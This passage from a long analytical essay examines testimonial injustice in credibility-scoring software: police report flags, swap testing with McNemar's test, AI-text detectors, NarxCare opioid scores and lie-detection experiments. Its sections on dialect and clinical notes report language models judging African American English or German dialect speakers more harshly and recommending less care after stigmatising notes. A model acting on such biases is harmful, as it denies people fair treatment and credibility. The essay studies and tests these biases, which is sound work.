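Blum adds that we learn little about most members of a group from a comparative rate. Of the people who reported robberies through an interpreter, 92% told the truth. He reserves the word "stereotype" for false or misleading generalisations, so he would apply it to "immigrants lie" but not to the comparison of 8% with 4%. He objects morally to every stereotype because it keeps people at a distance and stops the stereotyper from seeing them as individuals or noticing how much they differ from one another.

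Even when a group rate is valid, there is still the question of how to use it. When Blum was writing, Latino students had the highest drop-out rate of any major ethnic or racial group in the United States. He thinks a teacher should not treat a particular Latino student as likely to drop out, but might watch more closely for signs of trouble and step in earlier to help. Similarly, a police force could use the higher rate as a reason to offer better interpreters, in case bad translation makes honest statements look inconsistent, and this would help Marta get a fair hearing. Blum accepts some blunt rules, and discusses Frederick Schauer's example of making all pilots retire at 60 though some are still excellent. That rule doesn't accuse the pilots of anything, whereas a lower credibility score implies that Marta may be a liar.

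So nobody can settle the matter by asking whether a stereotype is good or bad evidence in general. *Some startling consequences of how stereotypes deceive us* (2025) similarly concludes from Puddifoot's work that people can assess how a stereotype arose and how it affects a particular person's judgement in a particular situation, but should try to avoid overall verdicts.

### Solomon and the skewed sample

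False stereotypes can also seem well supported. In *The Epistemology of Prejudice*, Begby discusses Solomon, who still thinks women are bad at abstract thinking after studying alongside very able women at university. Fricker and Arpaly call him prejudiced for this. Begby replies that they treat his belief as a claim about all women, which one clever woman would refute. Most stereotypes are more like "ducks lay eggs", which is true even though male ducks lay none. Solomon probably believes that women are less able on average, and he can say that he would expect to meet the exceptions at a university.

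Solomon's new experience may give him little reason to change his mind, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose he starts out 90% sure that women are less able than men on average. He expects 95% of the women at a selective university to be able thinkers if his view is true, and 98% if women and men are equally able. He meets 20 women there, and all of them are able thinkers. His confidence should fall only to about 83%. Suppose instead that he had met five women chosen at random from the whole country, where he would expect 30% of women to be able thinkers if his view is true and 50% if women and men are equally able. If all five were able thinkers, his confidence should fall from 90% to about 41%.

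One could blame Solomon for not looking for a better sample. Begby thinks this would condemn nearly everyone, because few people have checked the stereotype that used-car salesmen are dishonest either. He concludes that Solomon is prejudiced but may have made no culpable mistake in handling his evidence, though he accepts that after enough encounters Solomon could no longer rationally keep his belief. Vinten defends the usual view that irresponsible handling of evidence is part of what makes a belief a prejudice, and questions why anyone should start from Begby's unusual definition.

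The disagreement is partly about a word, but Begby's argument undermines developers' common defence that a program has no bias because it processed its data correctly. Solomon also processed his evidence correctly and was still biased. A program that learns only from reports that police chose to investigate is like Solomon at the university, because someone has already selected its data. Unlike Solomon, a police force can get a random sample fairly easily, by investigating a few hundred reports regardless of their scores, and it has a duty to treat complainants fairly. Begby's excuse of ordinary human laziness is therefore much weaker for a police force than for Solomon, who had just left his village.

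### Blame for what nobody noticed

Stereotypes often influence people before they have had a chance to think. In *Testimonial Injustice and the Puzzle of Hearer Culpability*, Agarwal (2025) asks how hearers can then be to blame for the beliefs that result. One answer is that their earlier conduct can make them responsible. For example, a detective who has skipped every course on interviewing and never reviewed his own mistakes may be responsible for a snap judgement that he couldn't have stopped at the time. Agarwal accepts this answer for some cases but argues that in others the speaker suffers a testimonial injustice even though the hearer is not culpable at all. He proposes redefining testimonial injustice to include wider social structures and treating blame as a matter of degree.

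The danger is that everyone is excused too easily. Boongaling already finds Fricker too sympathetic to people, such as Greenleaf, whose prejudices were common in their time, and worries that the popularity of a prejudice could become enough to excuse it. Software adds a further excuse because it can hide the stereotype as well as spread it. Milano and Prunkl (2025), in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, argue that profiling can deprive people of what they need to interpret their own experiences, which makes injustices hard or impossible to discover. Marta, for example, knows that the detective doesn't believe her but has no reason to suspect the interpreter.

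Agarwal's spectrum handles this reasonably well if it is applied to everyone involved. The detective sees only "probably false, 55%". He deserves little blame for the hidden weight, but he deserves some if he never asked what the label was based on or how often it was wrong. When a hearer can't tell how much credibility to give, Fricker advises looking for more evidence or reserving judgement, and the detective can do both without knowing any statistics. A developer who printed the list of weights, saw "interpreter" near the top and shipped the program anyway deserves far more blame. So does a manager who refused to let outsiders check it. A police force that finds out about the weight and keeps it can no longer plead ignorance. The credibility deficit can be unjust to Marta even if nobody deserves much blame for it.

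### Four questions to ask of an association

Someone who has found a stereotype in a tool can ask four questions about it.

1. Is the association disparaging? "Immigrants invent robberies" plainly is. The VeriPol weight that made reports containing the word "Chinese" look more truthful does not seem to be, though Blum warns that flattering stereotypes often have insulting ones attached, such as the idea that good students are boring.

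2. Is it relevant to whether this person is telling the truth? The rate has to come from the right population and concern actual lies, as opposed to lies that police happened to look for. An association with noise or untidiness has no business in a credibility score.

3. Can the person's own evidence change the result? The software might take the camera footage into account, or a detective might be free to overrule it. If neither is possible, the label treats Marta as nothing more than a member of a group, however accurate the group rate is.

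4. Could someone have corrected it? This includes the people who chose the training reports, set the target, read the weights or received complaints. If someone could have done so at a reasonable cost and didn't, the deficit is more than bad luck.

The third question matters most when the group rate is real, and the fourth when nobody meant any harm. If the weight on "interpreter" came from heavier questioning of immigrants, no evidence Marta offered could outweigh it, and the developers could see the list of weights, Marta has suffered an epistemic wrong even if everyone involved wished her well. She has not suffered one if the 8% came from a fair sample and the detective used it only as a starting point before he looked at the footage.

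## Testing whether identity changes the label

If the detective disbelieves Marta, she may suspect that he would have believed a woman with a local name. Arcila-Valenzuela and Páez (2022), in *Testimonial Injustice: The Facts of the Matter*, argue that nobody could establish this. Anyone who alleges a testimonial injustice has to show that the hearer has an identity prejudice, that the speaker received a credibility deficit, and that the prejudice caused the deficit. Except where hearers openly admit to racism or sexism, they hold that none of these three facts can be shown in a single exchange, although patterns across many exchanges can be.

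### Why a single human case is hard to prove

Hearers may not know that they are prejudiced, so psychologists use indirect measures. The best known, the Implicit Association Test, infers people's associations from their reaction times. The prejudices Fricker describes are lasting traits, but a person's scores on such tests correlate only weakly over days, weeks or months. Scores for race and gender are less stable than scores for political attitudes. Scores can change when people talk to a black experimenter or look at photographs of black celebrities, so some psychologists think the tests measure the situation more than the person. The philosopher Edouard Machery proposed averaging many tests of the same person, but a later study found little improvement after the first two or three.

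Even a reliable score would not show that prejudice caused a particular judgement. Arcila-Valenzuela and Páez cite an analysis of 492 studies, with 87,418 participants, which found no evidence that changes in people's implicit scores led to changes in their behaviour. They also imagine Fricker's shy speaker as an African American woman whom a white man is interviewing. He may be following a reliable rule about shifty manners, or he may be applying it more harshly because of her race. No existing test can show which he did on that occasion.

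They also doubt that a credibility deficit can be measured against a minimum, set by the evidence, that every hearer owes a speaker. Some hearers are more afraid of error than others, so a very cautious hearer with no prejudice could believe a woman less than a trusting sexist does. The usual signs of honesty are also poor evidence. Liars, for example, hold eye contact longer than truthful people. In one study, 509 people, including judges, police officers and psychiatrists, watched a video of ten people who were lying or telling the truth. Only members of the US Secret Service did better than chance at identifying the liars.

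This last argument is the weakest, because it mostly concerns judgements based on a speaker's manner. A detective who relies on a flag with known error rates has evidence for a rough figure, as in the police force where a flagged complainant still had a 68% chance of being honest. The word "undetectable" also seems too strong for single cases. Courts often decide that discrimination caused a particular dismissal, and they don't need certainty or a psychological test to do so. It is true, though, that an implicit-bias score can't prove what happened to Marta.

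Critics object that this approach demands scientific proof of something victims easily recognise, which puts an impossible burden on them. Arcila-Valenzuela and Páez reply that victims' experience matters, but that preventing discrimination also requires research into its causes. They add that hospitals already have enough evidence of staff dismissing women's pain to act without proving that any particular doctor is prejudiced. This is a good answer for a hospital planning reforms, but it does little for a patient seeking redress for what one doctor did.

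The patterns they accept come from experiments such as sending employers equivalent CVs under different names. An experimenter could also give one person many equivalent CVs from men and women. If that person consistently scored the women's CVs lower, this would reveal a tendency in that person, which they call general testimonial injustice. But they also mention an experiment in which participants gave women no less credibility than men.

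### What changes with software

We can't give Marta's statement to the detective twice, once under her own name and once under a local one, because he would remember the first version. A program that keeps no memory of earlier texts can judge each version afresh. If it always gives the same output for the same input, and changing only the name turns "probably true" into "probably false", then the name made the difference. This establishes a cause in a single case, which Arcila-Valenzuela and Páez think we can't do with a human hearer.

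Marta could therefore reasonably ask the police to run her statement again under another name. The check takes seconds and the police would have to do it, so the objection about burdening victims is much weaker. The result would not show whether anyone was prejudiced or whether she received less credibility than the evidence supports.

### How to run a swap test

The tester first decides which sign of identity to change, and the choice can reverse the result. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave two language models 2,219 writing prompts on sensitive topics. In some versions the user stated that he was black, and in others the instruction was in African American English. Stating the identity made the models refuse more often, while using the dialect cut refusals to almost none.

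The tester should next choose the texts, before seeing any results. They should resemble the ones the software handles in practice, so a police tool should be tested on real reports with the personal details replaced. The sample should include texts that score far from the threshold as well as close to it. The tester should also record each text's score, since a different name can raise a statement's score from 20% to 40% without changing its label.

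Each text then needs a second version that differs only in the marker. Swapping a name is simple, but rewriting a text in a dialect takes someone who knows the dialect well, and ideally a second person to check that the meaning hasn't changed. Haq and Saldías tried to edit as little as possible, but their dialect instructions included an interjection and a request for help that the plain instruction lacked. Some of the effect they found could come from those additions. It also helps to include control pairs, in which one local name replaces another. If the label changes as often in these pairs as in the others, the software is reacting to names in general, and the result isn't evidence that it treats immigrants differently.

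The tester runs each version in a fresh session with the same settings and instructions. Large language models can answer differently each time. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) therefore ran each text five times and took the most common answer. This reduces noise but can hide a real difference. If a model flags version A on 10% of runs and version B on 30%, a majority of five runs will flag A about 1% of the time and B about 16%. Most pairs will look unchanged, even though a police force that runs the software once is three times as likely to flag B as A. It is better to keep every run and report results for the number of runs the police use.

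### An example with 200 pairs

A tester makes two versions of each of 200 robbery statements, one with a local name and one with a name common among immigrants. The software flags 30 of the versions with local names and 44 of the versions with immigrant names as probably false.

| | B flagged | B not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flagged | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| A not flagged | 20 | 150 | 170 |
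| Total | 44 | 156 | 200 |

The label stays the same in 174 pairs, so the evidence comes from the other 26, where the software flags only one version. If the name had no systematic effect, these 26 should split about evenly. Instead, the software flags only B in 20 and only A in six.

McNemar's test measures how surprising that split is. It divides the square of the difference between the two counts by their sum, which gives (20 − 6)² / (20 + 6) = 196 / 26, or about 7.5. If the name made no difference, this statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time and reach 7.5 less than 1% of the time. The result is strong evidence that the immigrant name raises the chance of a flag on statements like these. If an analyst ignored the pairing and compared 30 out of 200 with 44 out of 200 as if the statements were unrelated, the statistic would be only about 3.2, and the analyst might wrongly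 conclude that the name had no effect.

The effect is seven percentage points (22% against 15%), but the statistic does not measure its size. Even a trivial difference produces a large statistic if there are enough pairs, and a serious one could easily go unnoticed with only 20. The name also helped the complainant six times. Kondapally and colleagues point out that averages can hide such cases because differences in opposite directions cancel out, so they also report the average size of the differences, ignoring direction. Random variation alone makes that figure greater than zero, so the tester needs to compare it with the difference between two runs of an identical text.

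### Dialect and language models

The best-known test of this kind for language models adapts a method sociolinguists have used since about 1960, in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in different dialects. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) used 2,019 tweets in African American English and their translations into standard American English. One tweet, about bad dreams, has "they be feelin too real", which is translated as "they feel too real". The researchers asked twelve models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, to complete sentences about what a person who says such things tends to be like. They worded the question in several ways because small changes in wording can affect the answer.

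When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 produced words like "intelligent" and "brilliant". But the words it linked most strongly with African American English included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant", even though the prompts didn't mention race. In imaginary trials where the defendant's statement was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the statement was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the researchers told the models that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose the death penalty over life in prison 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

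These figures combine the paired tweets with a second set in which the two dialects' tweets had different meanings. The second set is more realistic, because people who speak differently often talk about different things, but it isn't a swap test. Differences in content could therefore explain some of the 6.6-point gap in convictions. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because Hofmann and colleagues found consistent results in both sets.

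Later studies found similar bias in newer models. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) paired sentences from seven German dialects, including Bavarian, with standard German. Every model tested associated the dialects with negative adjectives and also showed the bias in its decisions. Calling someone a dialect speaker produced more bias than the dialect itself, so models do not always give polite answers to direct questions.

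Kondapally and colleagues reused the 2,019 American pairs with Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.0-mini, and asked for ratings from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. When the models rated one tweet at a time, they scored the standard version higher on nearly every good trait and lower on the bad ones. Most of the differences were small to moderate, but they grew when a model rated both versions side by side. For DeepSeek-V3, they grew by about half on average. A detective with forty robbery reports might well ask a program to rank them by credibility, and a test that gave the program one report at a time could underestimate the bias.

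The twelve traits did not include honesty. The largest differences were in how articulate, coherent and sophisticated the tweets seemed, and those traits bear on competence more than sincerity. All three models also date from 2024, so a police force would have to test the model it meant to use rather than assume that the leading models of late 2026 behave the same way.

### AI-text detectors and non-native writers

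Software that labels an essay "AI-generated" casts doubt on the sincerity of a student who says she wrote it herself. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays by Chinese students for the TOEFL, an English exam, and 88 essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.22% of the TOEFL essays and 5.19% of the American ones. 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays were flagged by at least one detector. The researchers explained that many detectors flag text that a language model can easily predict, and people with a small vocabulary tend to write predictably.

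The two groups differed in age and wrote about different things, so that comparison is not a swap. The researchers then came closer to one by having ChatGPT change the essays' vocabulary. More native-sounding words cut the rate for the TOEFL essays to 11.77%, while simpler words raised it for the American essays to 56.65%. Word choice therefore strongly affects the rate. But ChatGPT had written part of every altered essay, so a detector that flagged a simplified American essay was not entirely wrong.

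Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided this problem by using human editors. They collected 135,389 documents by non-native writers, mostly academic papers and application essays, along with professionally edited versions. On documents from before ChatGPT, the 13 detectors' false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. The researchers applied one fixed threshold to all the detectors, which may account for some of the extreme rates. Editing led some detectors to flag more documents and others to flag fewer. MAGE flagged 16.7% of the originals and 7.6% of the edited versions, while Fast-DetectGPT's rate rose from 25.2% to 31.6%. A student who paid for editing to avoid a false accusation could therefore make one more likely, depending on which detector her university used.

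Some newer commercial detectors do much better. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, found no systematic bias against non-native writers of Czech, whose grammatical mistakes made their essays harder to predict. But when the researchers ran one of these detectors, Plagramme, on the English essays from 2023, it wrongly flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, found that GPTZero, another commercial detector, flagged almost none of the essays that applicants to an American master's programme had submitted before ChatGPT was released. They found no sign of a higher false-positive rate for international applicants or those who had taken an English test. These applicants probably wrote better English than many of the students whom teachers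 check with such tools.

A detector can also be right about the text and still mislead its readers about the writer. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that the commercial detector Pangram flagged 64–80% of published abstracts that an AI had only lightly edited, and that GPTZero flagged 38–49%. English learners who use AI to translate their own work are at particular risk. The label "AI-generated" may be partly true of their text, but a teacher who takes it to mean that a student is lying about her ideas gives her too little credibility.

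### Unequal error rates without unequal treatment

A program can pass a swap test and still make more mistakes about one group. Suppose the police delete every name and nationality, and the software flags half of all short honest statements but only 5% of long ones. If 10% of honest local people's statements are short, it wrongly flags 9.5% of them. If interpreters' summaries make 40% of honest immigrants' statements short, it wrongly flags 23%. Changing Marta's name would never change her label, because the name is deleted before the software runs, but as an honest immigrant she would still be more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as an honest local person.

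Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2022), in *Justice in Misinformation Detection Systems*, describe research that found that hate speech detection programs wrongly labelled tweets in African American English as toxic at disproportionate rates. They also point out that people who report harmful posts are offering testimony. If a platform's software gives some groups' reports too little weight, it can add a testimonial injustice to the harm the posts have already done.

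To find unequal error rates, a tester needs texts whose correct labels are known. For AI detectors, the tester can usually use anything written before late 2022, because ChatGPT didn't exist yet. Police can't identify honest robbery reports by date, so they would need to investigate a random sample.

Unequal flag rates do not by themselves show unequal error rates. In 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay as AI-written for 69.3% of the international applicants in Isley and colleagues' study, compared with 38.6% of domestic applicants. It had flagged almost nobody in either group before ChatGPT was released, so the most likely explanation is that international applicants used AI more.

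Even when error rates are equal across groups, a flagged complainant is more likely to be honest if her group makes fewer false reports, as with the two imaginary police forces. A detective who gave every flagged complainant the same credibility would then be wrong about at least one group.

### What a swap can miss

Removing a name or an accent can leave other signs of identity in place. Marta's statement might mention her street, her church or her job as a cleaner, and the officer might have written "she claims" because he doubted her. Hofmann and colleagues found that single features of African American English, such as "ain't" or a missing "is", were enough to trigger the models' stereotypes. A tester can change more of these signs, but at some point the two versions stop being the same testimony. For example, if Marta was robbed outside her church, changing the church would change her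 account of the robbery.

Some identities have no obvious marker to change. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, tested complaints that detectors mistake autistic people's writing for a machine's. They ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector from 2019, which flagged 1.9% of posts from autism forums and 1.5% of posts from general ones. When they cut longer posts to exactly 300 words, the gap was similar, at 1.7% against 1.2%. This small gap may reflect differences in topic or in who posts where. A swap test could not settle the matter, because there is no agreed way to rewrite a post so that only the signs of its author's autism change.

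Finally, a changed label does not prove a credibility deficit. Arcila-Valenzuela and Páez point out that if women's CVs in their experiment receive lower scores than identical ones from men, the judgements are biased, but the men's scores may be the mistaken ones. Kondapally and colleagues faced the same problem when trying to train the bias out of Llama. They needed a target score for each pair, so they used the one the model had given the standard English version. This was a practical way to make the scores equal, but it couldn't show that they were accurate.

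If a name is no evidence of lying, two versions of a statement that differ only in the name deserve the same credibility, so different scores can't both be right. To find out which score is wrong, the tester needs some evidence of whether the statement is true. If street cameras had confirmed all 200 robberies in the worked example, every flag would be a mistake, and the software would be making more of these mistakes about people with immigrant names. If all 200 complainants had admitted lying, the flags would be correct, but the software would be missing more of the liars with local names. In either case, the police could pass a swap test by flagging more people with local names, but that wouldn't help Marta.

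## What people do when they see the label

A test of the software cannot show how much the detective lowers his opinion of Marta when he reads "probably false". In the imaginary police force where few complainants lied, a flag justified lowering a complainant's credibility from 95% to 68%. A detective who lowers it further creates a credibility deficit, even if the software works as its makers promised. He can also create one by treating a label as a measure of honesty when it measures something else. Critics say American doctors and pharmacists do this with NarxCare, the software that scores patients on their prescriptions for controlled drugs.

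### What a NarxCare score measures

NarxCare gives each patient separate scores for narcotics, sedatives and stimulants. According to Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023), the software calculates the narcotic score by counting the patient's prescribers, pharmacies and days of overlapping prescriptions, and totalling her doses of opioids and sedatives. It then ranks each figure from 0 to 99 against other patients in the state's records. In the overview's example, a patient's average ranks are 77 for prescribers, 61 for pharmacies, 84 for opioid dose, 0 for sedative dose and 57 for overlaps. Opioid dose has a weight of three, overlaps two and the others one, so the weighted average is (77 + 61 + 3 × 84 + 0 + 2 × 57) / 8 = 63. The last digit is the number of active narcotic prescriptions. She has two, so her score is 632.

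A high score can have an innocent explanation. Bamboo Health gives the example of a man with back pain who scores 671 and has seen 17 prescribers in a year. The company says this can happen when a clinic has many doctors or a patient has to rely on urgent care. In another example, a woman who takes sedatives for anxiety has a narcotic score of 30, although no pharmacy has ever dispensed a narcotic to her. The software adds these points to remind doctors that the two kinds of drug are dangerous together.

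Another number, the Overdose Risk Score, is meant to indicate how likely a patient is to die of an accidental overdose. It depends most on the patient's total opioid dose over the past year. That total includes drugs prescribed to treat addiction, so treatment can raise a patient's score.

Bamboo Health reports that 75% of the patients this score flagged in its original data had died of an overdose, a precision of 75%. The score flagged 57% of the patients who died and 19% of those who didn't. These figures are consistent only if the two groups were the same size, since 57 / (57 + 19) = 75%. But the company's data contained about 100 living patients for every death. At that ratio, the same rates give a precision of 57 / (57 + 1,900), or about 3%. In a later test on another state's data, the score flagged 63% of the patients who died and 59% of those who didn't, so a flag barely distinguished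 the two groups. Very high scores were more informative, since about 4% of the patients who scored 600 or more had died, compared with 1% of those who scored below 200.

Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, tried to rebuild the model from Bamboo Health's description, using Californian prescription records and a national set of insurance claims. Their versions had a precision of between 1% and 32%. They suggest that the company may have used features or processing steps that it hasn't disclosed. The base rate could explain much of the gap. The outcome occurred in about 1% of the Californian patients and one in nine of the insured ones, and Bamboo Health's own error rates would give a precision of about 3% and 27% in those groups. (The comparison is rough, because Wang and colleagues predicted addiction treatment and opioid-related harm instead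 of death.)

A rival score from Epic, a large supplier of medical-records software, has the same weakness. Anson's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has ‘Too Many False Alarms’* describes a study in which Epic's software rated 2,665 patients as high risk. Only 185 of them, about 7%, had an overdose or a diagnosis of opioid use disorder in the following year.

### Kathryn's case

In July 2020, an American hospital discharged a woman called Kathryn after giving her opioids for a few days, although she was still unwell. She has endometriosis, which causes severe abdominal pain that she could usually control with opioid tablets. The hospital gave her little explanation beyond a remark about "how high some risk scores are in your chart". Nobody had told her that software was scoring her. She knew that she had never misused drugs, but her gynaecologist stopped treating her and pharmacies refused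 to serve her.

Pozzi (2023), in *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, takes the case from a report in *Wired* and argues that Kathryn suffered a testimonial injustice. Hearers often rely on what Fricker calls markers of trustworthiness, signs they take to show whether a speaker is reliable, such as being a gentleman in seventeenth-century England. A doctor hardly needs such a marker when an X-ray shows a broken bone. But chronic pain may not show on a scan, so the doctor has to decide whether to trust the patient, and a number that looks objective seems to answer that question. Pozzi argues that NarxCare scores have become markers of trustworthiness in this way.

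The way hospitals display the scores makes this more likely. Bamboo Health encourages doctors to look at them early in an appointment, and many hospital systems show them beside the patient's vital signs, so a doctor may know that Kathryn scores 632 before she says where it hurts.

Pozzi argues that Kathryn's denial carried little weight partly because the software had more authority than she did, and because she couldn't point out a mistake in a calculation that nobody had shown her. In a companion paper, *Automated opioid risk scores* (2023), Pozzi adds that doctors who prescribe opioids to high-scoring patients risk being known as overprescribers and even losing their licences.

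However, doctors' fear of losing their licences complicates the charge of testimonial injustice, because a doctor who refused Kathryn out of fear would wrong her even if the doctor believed her.

A bare denial is also weak evidence. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 20% chance that a patient misuses opioids. Every patient who doesn't misuse them will deny it, but so will perhaps 95% of those who do. Her denial therefore raises the probability that she doesn't misuse them from 80% to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.19), or about 81%. A doctor who barely changes his mind after hearing it has reasoned correctly. The injustice is more likely to lie in what he does next. Kathryn could have explained who had prescribed each drug and why, and her doctor could have checked this with a phone call.

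Pozzi thinks the software also makes the injustice structural. If one doctor is prejudiced against women in pain, a colleague may notice and overrule him, but every doctor and pharmacist the patient turns to sees the score. Pozzi calls the result a "contestability vacuum", in which a patient has no way to get a wrong score corrected.

The evidence that doctors generally treat the scores this way is weaker. Pozzi cites a 2017 study by Leichtling and colleagues, in which clinicians said they declined to prescribe to new patients with worrying prescription records unless the condition was acute and verifiable. They may have been reacting to the records themselves, which doctors could read before the scores existed. Pozzi also relies on Oliva's *Dosing Discrimination* (2022), which reports that NarxCare draws on criminal records and histories of sexual trauma. But Bamboo Health's overview lists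 nine inputs to the Overdose Risk Score, all from prescription records. If the overview is right, Pozzi's objection that the score penalises heavily policed minorities for their criminal records doesn't apply to that version. Her objection that it penalises people with complicated illnesses, who need several doctors, would still apply.

### How the United States regulates the scores

NarxCare is still widely used, perhaps more widely than Bamboo Health's figure of more than 20 states suggests. *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* reports that 52 of the country's 54 prescription monitoring programmes have adopted it. Anson says that Walmart and CVS pharmacies also use it.

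The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that software supporting a clinician's decisions can be exempt if, among other conditions, it lets the clinician independently review the basis for a recommendation and not rely primarily on it. Wang and colleagues doubt that NarxCare allows such a review. They also point out that FDA guidance treats software that produces a risk score for a disease as a device. Yet the FDA has never required NarxCare to pass its checks before going on the market. In 2023 a campaign group, the Center for U.S. Policy, asked the FDA to remove NarxCare from the market, but the agency rejected the petition on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the scores are accurate or whether doctors misuse them.

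### Do lie detectors make people accuse more?

In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond to a label about lying. They asked 986 people to write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, with a £2 bonus if a reader believed the false one. They then trained a classifier on the 1,536 usable statements, and it was correct about 67% of the time.

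Another 2,040 people each judged one statement and earned £0.50 for a correct answer. They knew that half the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer money. The researchers divided them into four groups of 510. One group had no software, and another always saw the software's verdict. Members of the other two groups could ask for the verdict for £0.05, but the researchers withheld it from one of these groups and refunded the money.

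Without software, people accused 19% of the writers. The rate was 30% among people who always saw the verdict and 32% among those who could buy it. Among people who could ask for the verdict but never received it, the rate was 23%, not significantly different from the group without software. So the verdict itself seems to have caused the increase.

More accusations do not necessarily mean more injustice, because half the writers were lying. Readers can use the published rates to calculate how many of the accused were honest.

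| | Liars accused | Honest writers accused | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without software | 16% | 23% | 46% |
| People who always saw the verdict | 37% | 24% | 56% |
| People who could buy the verdict | 33% | 31% | 51% |
| Software alone | 81% | 47% | 67% |

When everyone saw the software's verdict, nearly all the extra accusations fell on liars. When people had to buy the verdict to see it, many more fell on honest writers. Only about a third of that group bought it, but those who did usually followed it. When the software called a statement a lie, 85% of buyers accused the writer, compared with 40% of the people who were shown the verdict automatically. A police force that shows its flags only to detectives who ask for them may therefore be showing them to the detectives most likely to follow them.

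Following a flag was reasonable in this experiment, because 63% of the statements the software called lies were lies. But the participants had to guess how reliable the software was. If detectives follow flags as readily where only 5% of complainants lie, most of the people they accuse will be honest. The experiment can't show whether detectives would do this, since its participants were judging strangers' weekend plans for small sums.

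### Doctors and language models reading notes

A label can also lower a reader's opinion of someone without mentioning lying. In *Do Words Matter?*, Goddu, O'Conor and colleagues (2018) randomly gave medical students and junior doctors (413 in total, according to ECRI's *Stigmatizing Language in Medical Records*) one of two notes about the same imaginary patient, a man with sickle cell disease, which causes attacks of severe pain. One note called him "narcotic dependent", mentioned that his girlfriend was sitting on his bed with her shoes on, and quoted him as having pain "up in my arms and legs". The other described his medication in clinical terms, noted that his girlfriend was there, and paraphrased what he said about his pain.

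Readers of the first note had more negative attitudes to the patient than readers of the neutral note (an average score of 20.3 against 25.1) and chose less aggressive pain treatment (4.7 against 5.3). These figures come from a 2019 correction. Shoes on a bed are not evidence about anyone's pain. The results don't show how much of the difference came from disbelief, because a doctor could believe the patient and still treat him less generously out of dislike.

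In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extended the experiment to nine large language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. They wrote neutral notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, then inserted up to 21 phrases that expressed doubt or blamed or insulted the patient. For example, "still has 10/10 pain" became "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10.'" They left test results and vital signs unchanged. They also gave each case 128 combinations of details such as name, age, sex and race.

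All nine models recommended less intensive care after reading the stigmatising notes. A single stigmatising sentence changed decisions, and more sentences had a larger effect. The models also gave more negative answers to a questionnaire about attitudes to the patient, which included items on how likely he is to exaggerate his discomfort or try to manipulate his doctors. These two items come closer to measuring credibility than the choice of treatment does. Asking the models to reason for longer helped a little. Having them rewrite the notes neutrally first worked less well, possibly because they missed some of the biased wording.

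Some of the paired phrases differ in content as well as tone. The neutral version of "narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently" gives the number of pain crises the patient has each year, which is a medical reason for his visits to the emergency department. So part of the effect could come from missing information. This makes little difference to the patient, since real notes that insult people may leave out the same facts. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sheth and colleagues as further evidence that such notes influence human doctors.

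### Is over-trust a prejudice?

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output more than the evidence warrants. Hummel accepts that it is well documented among clinicians who use decision software. But a doctor who trusts software too much, and so disbelieves a patient, may not be prejudiced in Fricker's sense, so Hummel concludes that automation bias alone does not clearly amount to epistemic injustice.

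He is right about some cases. If Marta's detective believes the software is 90% reliable because its manufacturer said so, and would distrust a bank manager just as much after the same flag, he has made a mistake about software. On Fricker's account, he does Marta no testimonial injustice unless the label passes on somebody else's prejudice.

The best reply is that over-trust doesn't explain what happened to Kathryn. A doctor who trusted her Narx Score too much would be too sure that she had received a lot of opioids from several prescribers. Kathryn could have agreed with all of that. To conclude that she was lying about her pain or her drug use, the doctor also had to assume that people with such records are addicts and that addicts lie. That assumption is a disparaging stereotype, and it didn't come from Bamboo Health's software. Pozzi notes that the stigma of addiction already makes doctors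 less inclined to believe patients who need opioids. A doctor who over-trusts the score then uses it to support this existing prejudice.

This reply works less well for a label that reads "probably false", because readers don't need a stereotype to disbelieve someone after seeing those words. It also needs evidence about particular readers. A hospital could show doctors the same score and the same prescriptions for an elderly white cancer patient and a young black man with sickle cell disease. If they doubted the young man's account of his pain more, their trust in the software couldn't explain the difference, since it would be the same for both patients. The hospital could also check whether a low score makes doctors more willing to believe a patient. Doctors who simply over-trust the software should be swayed by low scores as well as high ones. The people who bought the verdict in von Schenk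 and colleagues' experiment over-trusted it in both directions, with 94% accepting "true" and 85% accepting "lie". If doctors act on high scores and ignore low ones, they are probably looking for reasons to refuse.

### How a label grows worse with time

Copying can make one piece of evidence look like several. In the police force where 5% of reports are false, a flag multiplies the odds of a lie by nine. Suppose an officer copies the flag into his own summary as "credibility concerns". A detective who treats the flag and the summary as independent warnings will multiply the odds by nine twice, from 1:19 to 81:19. He will then give the complainant a 19% chance of being honest, when the correct figure is 68%.

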